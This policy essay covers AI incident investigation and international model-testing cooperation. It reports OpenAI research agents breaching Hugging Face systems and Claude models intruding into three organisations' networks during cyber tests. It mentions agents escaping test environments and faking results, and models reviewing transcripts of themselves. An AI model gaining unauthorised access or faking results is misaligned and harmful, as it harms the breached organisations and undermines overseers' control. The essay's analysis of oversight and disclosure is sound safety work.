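Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions. It first sent the log to leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept stolen credentials and other sensitive evidence in-house. The company estimates that AI did in hours what would usually take days.

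OpenAI (2026) says it later added Hugging Face to its programme that gives vetted defenders wider access to its models, though this access would have been more useful a week earlier. Developers could approve incident responders in advance, including security firms that serve many small clients, and agree on an emergency telephone number. An attacker might pose as a responder, so somebody has to check identities, which is much easier before an attack than during one.

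Hugging Face recommends that defenders also have a suitable model ready on their own machines. This is sensible for a technology company, but most hospitals would need someone else to run the model.

### Containment and public review

Each company contained its own part of the incident. Hugging Face closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. OpenAI began stopping the test on 19 July. By 23 July it had shut down all work involving that family of research models, and two days later it stopped training the model. It also found four accounts that the agents had used on other services, and promised to tell the services' owners directly.

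Information became public in stages. Hugging Face followed its first notice with a 23-page account on 28 July, to which OpenAI contributed. Fortune (2026) described strong pressure on OpenAI to share its own lessons, which it did in detail four weeks later. Public databases offered less detail. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, has a machine-written summary dated 20 July, when the public did not yet know whose agent it was. Such a monitor is useful for counting incidents, but it cannot supply evidence that the companies have kept private.

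OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its account of what happened on the two networks. It also invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to examine the models' behaviour. In *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) credit OpenAI for bringing in respected researchers but object to the conditions. Three people had six days to study well over a thousand transcripts. They could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although the activity started earlier and continued afterwards. They also had no access to the unreleased model that ran 95% of the agents.

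The reviewers had so much evidence that they had to use GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, although Sol was one of the models under investigation. They obtained a much fuller dataset only towards the end, and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt said it changed their understanding a great deal. The review is still the best independent account of the incident, but the reviewers needed more time and OpenAI should not have set the scope.

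On 28 July, METR had proposed a more thorough approach, publishing an outline of the questions that an outside investigation should answer and the access it might need. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically, and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which AI agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

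Several public bodies also made inquiries, though none is a specialist accident investigator. The FBI declined to comment in July (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve documents. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation in September. He accused OpenAI of giving METR and Redwood too little information, and asked for internal communications and technical details by 1 October (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. The European Commission was also asking questions.

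The United States used to have a body better suited to this, the Cyber Safety Review Board. Its officials and private experts investigated major incidents and published their conclusions, including a critical report on Microsoft in 2024. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. A successor for AI incidents would need technical staff and the power to compel companies to cooperate, which the board lacked.

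### Anthropic searches its own records

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 transcripts of its cyber tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the tests, had left them connected.

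Two of the three organisations did not know about the intrusions until Anthropic told them, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026). Anthropic found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen sensitive data. It suspended cyber tests that might reach the public internet and urged other developers to check their own records. That summer, Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing, as Sabin notes.

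Anthropic's first search missed a January intrusion by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff found it in August, in a set of transcripts the search had skipped, while assembling transcripts for METR. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This result calls for some caution because Claude was again reviewing transcripts of Claude models, though it is mildly reassuring that the search rediscovered all four known cases.

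The organisation affected in the January case waited at least seven months to hear about it. Anthropic and OpenAI were slow to find the intrusions, but both contacted their known victims soon after they did. A law requiring developers to notify victims within, say, 72 hours of discovering an intrusion would therefore have made little difference. A duty to review test records promptly for signs of outside access would have helped more, and Anthropic's search suggests that AI has made this feasible even for very large archives.

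California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, shows how hard it is to decide which incidents companies must report. Developers generally have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state, but most of the law's definition covers only incidents involving death, injury or a catastrophe. One part covers models that deceive their developers to get round controls, except in some tests. An agent that enters a stranger's network during a test and harms nobody could fall outside the definition. A simpler rule would require developers to report any unauthorised access by their models to someone else's system.

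All four Anthropic incidents happened in tests from the same supplier. This partly supports shared test facilities, since a specialist host could check its network's isolation more carefully than each customer does. But a mistake at the host would expose every customer's models to the internet, so an outside party should also inspect the host. Public ownership is not enough protection by itself, as UK AISI's accident this summer shows.

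Anthropic planned an outside review of the incidents by METR. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) blames the incidents on poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In October, Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR. At the time, it was also in early talks with Hugging Face about Hugging Face becoming an evaluator. Continuous access should let reviewers start from records they already understand and avoid the hurried introduction that OpenAI's reviewers had, though Anthropic still controls the access.

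### Liability and antitrust law

Hawley asked OpenAI's Sam Altman, "Who is held liable when AI goes rogue?" The answer is unclear, partly because hacking laws usually depend on a person's intent. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. When OpenAI came forward, it was not known whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

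A company that fears a lawsuit has a reason to share less. OpenAI retained CrowdStrike and other experts to assist its outside lawyers, a common arrangement that can help a company keep some of the experts' work confidential. OpenAI still published a good deal, but a more cautious company might not.

Aviation offers two remedies. US law bars the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports from use in lawsuits for damages, so investigators can explain a crash without deciding who should pay for it. Victims can still sue using other evidence. Pilots can also report near-misses confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. A similar scheme for AI developers could have encouraged OpenAI to report the June alert. As with software flaws, the protection should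 not cover a developer who reports a problem and then fails to fix it.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) also takes aviation and healthcare as models, because their records of accidents and near-misses reveal patterns that a single case cannot. The comparison is imperfect because an aircraft accident leaves wreckage and usually happens in public, while an AI company may hold the only record of what its agent did. The law would therefore need to require developers to keep transcripts long enough for an investigation.

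Antitrust law is a smaller obstacle to sharing cyber threat information than companies sometimes suggest. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The 2015 information-sharing act also exempts such sharing from antitrust law, if the act is still in force. A company can therefore warn a rival about a stolen password or a suspicious server with fairly little antitrust risk.

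OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would take a greater antitrust risk if they agreed to suspend a kind of test, or to delay their next models until they had fixed a problem, even if their motive was safety. The Justice Department can review a proposed agreement and say whether it would object. Companies should get that answer before an emergency, and keep prices and launch plans out of their discussions. A government order to pause would mostly avoid the antitrust risk, but someone in government would need the authority to give it.

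### Commercial and classified secrets

A transcript of a failed test can reveal how a company trains its models, what it plans to release and how to repeat the attack. Other defenders rarely need all of this; in the first hours, they need the addresses, accounts and files the attacker used. The companies most closely affected need more detail, and an independent investigator may need to run the model. Sharing evidence in these stages would have let Hugging Face and OpenAI match what they had found without exchanging source code.

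Trade secrets are a weaker reason for withholding information from an investigator who works on the company's premises under a confidentiality agreement. Jackson and Ford accept that OpenAI might have had good reasons for limiting the review, such as the size of the task. As with Anthropic's redactions, outsiders cannot judge those reasons. An official with the right to see everything could at least check whether the omissions changed the conclusions.

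Intelligence agencies may recognise an attacker but be unable to reveal how they did so. They can often remove the source and release only the useful part, such as an address to block, so that people without security clearance, such as a hospital's network manager, can read it and act on it. Clearances for a few people at each large company also help, provided those people can act on what they learn.

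### Free-riding and small organisations

Hugging Face paid for its investigation and endured the embarrassment of publishing it, while other companies learned from it for free, so every organisation would like others to go first. Anthropic's search is encouraging because one company's openness prompted another's, but OpenAI had little choice but to go public once Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Voluntary sharing is least reliable for incidents that only the developer knows about.

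An information-sharing centre could reduce free-riding by giving fuller warnings to members who contribute, but a rural clinic has nothing to contribute. Large developers and cloud companies could therefore have a duty to share evidence, while small organisations receive warnings without having to share any. Public money should cover the centre's basic costs, because the benefits extend well beyond its members. Private donors already pay for some of the expertise. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, partly to investigate AI incidents, but it has no duty to help a hospital during an attack.

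Federal support can also end. CISA stopped funding the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which serves state and local governments, at the end of September 2025, and the center began charging for membership. Governments with the smallest security budgets are the most likely to leave over a fee, and they also most need the warnings.

A small bank or water utility would need more than free membership. Hugging Face had an automated system that detected the intrusion, engineers who could rebuild its machines, and computers that could run a large AI model. A small utility may have one person looking after all its technology. It needs short instructions, such as which password to change or which connection to block, and someone to call if they don't work.

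The most practical way to protect small organisations is often through the firms that already manage computers for hundreds of them. A centre could give those firms early warnings and pre-approved access to capable models if they agree to extend the protection to every customer. The firms would become more attractive targets, since breaking into one would give an attacker a way into all its clients. Their access should therefore come with security checks and practice on a shared cyber range before their first real incident.

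## Can governments share testing across borders?

Governments freely share test methods and software, and they share some results, but few share secret tests or unreleased models. Even Britain and the United States, which have worked together most closely, had a dispute over access in September 2026. Countries with no leading AI developer have the most to gain, because they often depend on models they can't inspect before release.

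### From methods to unreleased models

The table runs roughly from the easiest thing to share to the hardest.

| What governments share | Example | Why it takes trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Methods | The International Network's guidance on automated tests | Very little, since the authors publish it anyway |
| Test software | UK AISI's Inspect | Users rely on someone else's code, including its scoring |
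| Results | CAISI and UK AISI's assessment of Kimi K3 | The recipient may act on a score without seeing every choice behind it |
| Staff | Exchanges of experts under the 2024 UK–US agreement | Visitors learn things that nobody writes down, and remember them if relations sour |
| Secret test sets | UK AISI's private cyber ranges | One leak can spoil a test for everyone, and the questions may reveal what an intelligence agency knows |
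| Unreleased models | The joint UK–US tests of late 2024 | Each extra tester adds to the risk of theft, and the developer also has to agree |

The order isn't strict, since a classified result can be more sensitive than an ordinary set of test questions. But unreleased models differ from everything above them because they belong to a company. UK AISI can give Australia its own software, but to share an unreleased OpenAI model it would also need OpenAI's agreement, and the developer's own government may object.

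Britain has agreed to share more with some countries than with others. AISI describes its May 2026 agreement with Australia's institute as covering best practices and research findings. The April 2024 agreement with the United States went much further, covering joint tests, staff exchanges and shared access to models.

### The International Network's joint exercises

The International Network developed from a statement on AI safety science that governments released at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, according to the Australian Department of Industry. It began work that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

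For its launch, the Network ran a pilot test led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on academic knowledge, several languages, and whether it invented facts that were missing from a text it was given. An open-weight model suited the test because every participant could run the same one without asking for access.

Singapore led a larger exercise in early 2025 to check whether safeguards work equally well in different languages. Participants tested two open-weight models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. An AI judge and human reviewers both marked the answers.

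The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, but so did the reliability of the AI judge. If the judge incorrectly grades answers in one language, the safeguards can look weaker or stronger in that language than they are. The participants also concluded that translators need to adapt prompts to the local culture. A literal translation of a question about American tax fraud, for example, might make little sense in Kenya.

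The samples were also too small for fine comparisons, so the exercise was more useful for finding faults in the method than for ranking languages. If the organisers had spread 6,000 prompts evenly over ten languages and five types of harm, each combination would have had 120. A model that answered 90% of those safely would have a 95% Wilson interval of about 83% to 94%. A gap of a few points between Malay and French on one type of harm could easily be chance.

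A third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the work on hacking. Participants ran open and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks. They focused on how to run such tests more than on the scores. That was sensible for a new kind of test, but it means the exercise provides little evidence about which models are dangerous.

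The published lists of participants for the second and third exercises include every member of the Network except the United States.

### When two laboratories disagree

The joint American and British test of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, which was not part of these exercises, best illustrates how laboratories can differ. The American institute used 40 public hacking challenges, of which o1 solved 45% and the best of the other models solved 35%. The British institute used 47 challenges, some public and some private. Of those the institute rated "apprentice" level, o1 solved 36% and the best comparison model solved 46%.

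o1 was the best of the group at hacking in the American tests, but another model beat it in the British tests, so someone who saw only one set of results would have had a different view of which model was stronger from someone who saw only the other. Neither institute necessarily made a mistake, since they used different tasks and o1 led the American tests by only four challenges out of 40.

This is a good argument for common methods, because without them nobody can tell whether a difference in results comes from the model or the laboratory. But it also counts against making every test identical. If both institutes had used the American set, nobody would have learned that o1's lead depended on the choice of challenges. It would be sensible for each laboratory to run a shared core of tests and add some of its own.

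### A narrower Network

The Network has since concentrated on methods. When members met in San Diego in December 2025, they dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the Network's name and Britain became its coordinator, according to a British government press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. In July 2026 they met in Seoul, alongside a machine learning conference, and completed their first guidance document.

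Singapore's institute has also published a blog post on testing whole AI systems rather than the models inside them. According to AISI's summary, the post discusses how to build realistic test environments and how to measure both a system's result and how the system reached it. This approach suits countries that buy most of their AI from abroad. A hospital in such a country may use an American model with local records, local software and its own instructions to staff, and the developer is unlikely to have tested that combination.

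The narrower focus probably helped keep the United States involved after the Trump administration turned away from "safety". But even technical standards have a political side. NIST wrote in February 2026 that American participation was meant partly to "counter authoritarian influence", and that CAISI would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the discussions. After two years, the Network has made tests easier to compare but has not given its smaller members access to unreleased models.

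### Britain, the United States and Mythos 5.1

Britain and the United States had a good record of working together until autumn 2026. Their institutes ran joint tests in 2024, tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards by attacking them in 2025, and assessed Kimi K3 together in July 2026.

Anthropic then withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported fears in Britain that only the US government would get to review frontier models.

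The loss was partial. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards, and Fable 5.1 is available for general use, so UK AISI could still test the model as a customer would. But it could not do so before release, and Fable's extra safeguards block some of the hacking tasks that a tester would want to measure.

Politico reported a likely explanation on 24 September: the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Politico cited a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to a Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

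*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which had also helped persuade OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. The official said the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and described this as existing policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

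Officials on both sides have acknowledged the request, but only anonymously, and nobody has published its text. The evidence that the request caused Anthropic's decision is weaker. Anthropic's announcement said that only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 and that it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners. This is consistent with the request having caused the decision, but Anthropic did not say that the government had told it to exclude UK AISI.

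On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position and that developers could again give Britain early access. The newspaper credited private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister (Butcher, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

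*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows that AISI has kept or regained deep access to OpenAI's models. But the results appeared on 1 December, after both models had launched, so they don't prove that OpenAI gave AISI early access. It is less clear whether Anthropic has resumed giving AISI access to its models.

### Should the United States test first?

The administration's concern was reasonable. If a model can find unknown flaws in American government systems, officials will want to fix those flaws before more people can use the model. Adding another tester also creates more accounts that could be stolen and more chances of an accident, and UK AISI had a serious accident that summer.

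But Britain runs much of the same software and needs a head start on repairs for the same reason. UK AISI also has more money and staff than CAISI, and developers have credited it with finding flaws in their recent models. Excluding UK AISI could leave American products less secure.

Testing one after the other is slow too. If each country took 30 days, the two reviews would take 60 days, and the companies would have to either delay the launch or release the model before Britain had finished. The two governments could avoid this by testing at the same time, which would take 30 days in total, and promising to report serious flaws to each other immediately. If the Americans wanted extra protection, both teams could use the model on a secure American system.

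The 2024 agreement explicitly covered shared access to models, but it did not prevent the request. A future agreement would be more useful if it specified when each government gets access to a model, what either government can do to block that access, and how much notice it must give. It couldn't force a company to cooperate, but the company would at least know what both governments had agreed to.

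### Countries without a leading developer

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that allied users can lose a frontier model overnight. If Britain can lose access at short notice, countries with less influence in Washington and no comparable institute are in a weaker position. These countries have four main options, which they can combine.

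Few countries could match UK AISI's budget of nearly $90 million, but a small national institute can still test released models in local languages and check the products that its country's hospitals and tax offices want to buy. It can afford the computing for modest tests, but hiring people who can build cyber ranges and interpret the results is harder. It also has little to offer developers in return for early access, so it will usually start testing a model after it is on sale.

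Several countries could set up a joint laboratory and share the cost of ranges and specialists. Together they would also have more influence over developers. The closest existing example is the EU AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for 27 countries. Members would have to agree on who sees a dangerous result first, and what happens if the developer's home country is also a member. Intelligence agencies would probably refuse to give their best tests to staff from a dozen countries, so pooling works best for unclassified tests.

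Governments could recognise each other's test results. About 30 countries already do this for the security of ordinary computer products, through the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. Some members issue no certificates and only accept those of others. But since 2014 the arrangement has mostly covered only lower levels of assurance. Governments want closer control over the checks that matter most to them, and would probably want the same for tests of AI models' hacking ability.

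Recognising another country's testing costs little, but it has two weaknesses for AI. First, a model's score can be out of date within months, whereas a router's certificate may be useful for years. It therefore makes more sense to recognise a laboratory that keeps testing new versions than a single result. Second, the recognising country depends on the laboratory's choice of what to test. A government that relied on CAISI's public reports would learn a good deal about Chinese models and very little about American ones.

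Comparing results also requires knowing what access the testers had. RUSI points out that there is no shared understanding of "adequate" access, and that the EU's code of practice asks for "appropriate access" without defining it. Any recognition agreement should require the testing laboratory to state whether it tested the model with reduced safeguards, how much computing power it used and when it ran the tests.

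A law can require developers to let officials test a model as a condition of selling it in the country. The EU is taking this approach, and developers would be reluctant to leave its market of about 450 million people. They might decide not to sell in a small country that did the same. A small country would do better to put the requirement in government contracts, or to agree on the same terms with its neighbours so that a developer that refused would lose access to the whole region's market.

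Other governments can also limit the EU's ability to compel access. According to RUSI, AI companies are already reluctant to give the EU AI Office access because it is a regulator. If the EU required a company to share a model and Washington told it not to, the company could obey both only by staying out of the European market. European users would then lose the model, and European testers still wouldn't see it before release.

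Some governments are instead choosing open-weight models, which they can download. RUSI notes that Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and that regional projects include Latam-GPT in Latin America and SEA-LION in Southeast Asia. Open-weight models are easier to inspect, and nobody can withdraw a copy that a country already has. But they may be less capable, and a country that doesn't train its own will still depend on a foreign developer for the next version.

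Most countries would probably do best with a small institute that tests local uses and relies on at least two foreign laboratories for the expensive tests of dangerous abilities. The institute needs enough expertise to notice when those laboratories disagree, as they did over o1. Access clauses in government contracts would add some protection at little cost. A pooled laboratory is more attractive if the countries already share a regulator or a market.

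### The Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to turn some of this cooperation into an international agreement. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails". People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. The public should be confident that AI is used for good and kept away from "bad actors".

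The part about independent experts is the most relevant to testing, but it leaves open who counts as independent, whether they see models before release and who pays them. A government that favours auditors hired by the companies, as the Trump administration does, could accept this wording as easily as one that wants public inspectors. Broad wording makes agreement easier but could let every country sign without changing anything. UK AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and those details may show how demanding Britain intends to be.

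Burnham also offered UK AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. The institute can easily provide software, training and advice, and could let visiting staff help run its cyber ranges. It probably can't show them an unreleased American model without the developer's permission, and events in September showed that the White House may want a say too. The latest British budget put another £500 million into a package that covers testing frontier AI, cyber defence, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement doesn't specify how much is for testing, or whether any will help other countries.

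The G20 would bring in important countries outside the Network, including China, India and Brazil. But Kenya and Singapore belong to the Network and are not G20 members, so Britain would need to involve them separately. Singapore's involvement matters especially because it led much of the joint testing.

Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico article, lists the obstacles as American reservations, Chinese ambitions, disagreements within the British government, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable. Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, who used Britain's last G20 presidency to rally rich countries behind tighter financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. The comparison is a little optimistic, because the banks' failures had already hurt most G20 economies when Brown acted, while governments still disagree about how dangerous AI is and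 whether rules would make them lose their lead.

### Testing with China

A testing agreement that included China would cover developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, which make many of the best open-weight models. It could give Western testers early access to these models and information about their training and safeguards, both of which they lack now.

Distrust between the United States and China makes nearly every kind of sharing harder. Lutnick told CAISI to look for backdoors in adversaries' AI, so China would have reason to suspect that a joint test was also an intelligence operation. The United States would suspect the same of China. Exchanging secret hacking tests would show each side which weaknesses the other knew about. Even working together to bring out a model's full ability could teach the other side to build a better attacker. Exchanging unreleased models looks out of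 reach while the White House hesitates to let Britain see them.

Sharing methods and some results is more realistic. Both countries could repeat the Network's 2024 pilot by running the same open-weight model on the same public tasks and comparing their scores. Neither would have to reveal secrets, and any mismatch in the scores would show where their methods differed. They could start with a subject of little military value, such as whether safeguards work as well in Mandarin as in English.

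Chemical weapons inspections suggest a more ambitious approach. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has samples analysed by at least two designated laboratories, which must keep passing proficiency tests. Laboratories in both the United States and China have qualified. Laboratories in different countries could similarly test the same AI model and report separately to a neutral body. But the chemical weapons system depends on a treaty that gives inspectors the right to collect samples. No treaty gives anyone a comparable right to an unreleased AI model, so for now this approach would work only with models that developers have already published or agree to hand over.
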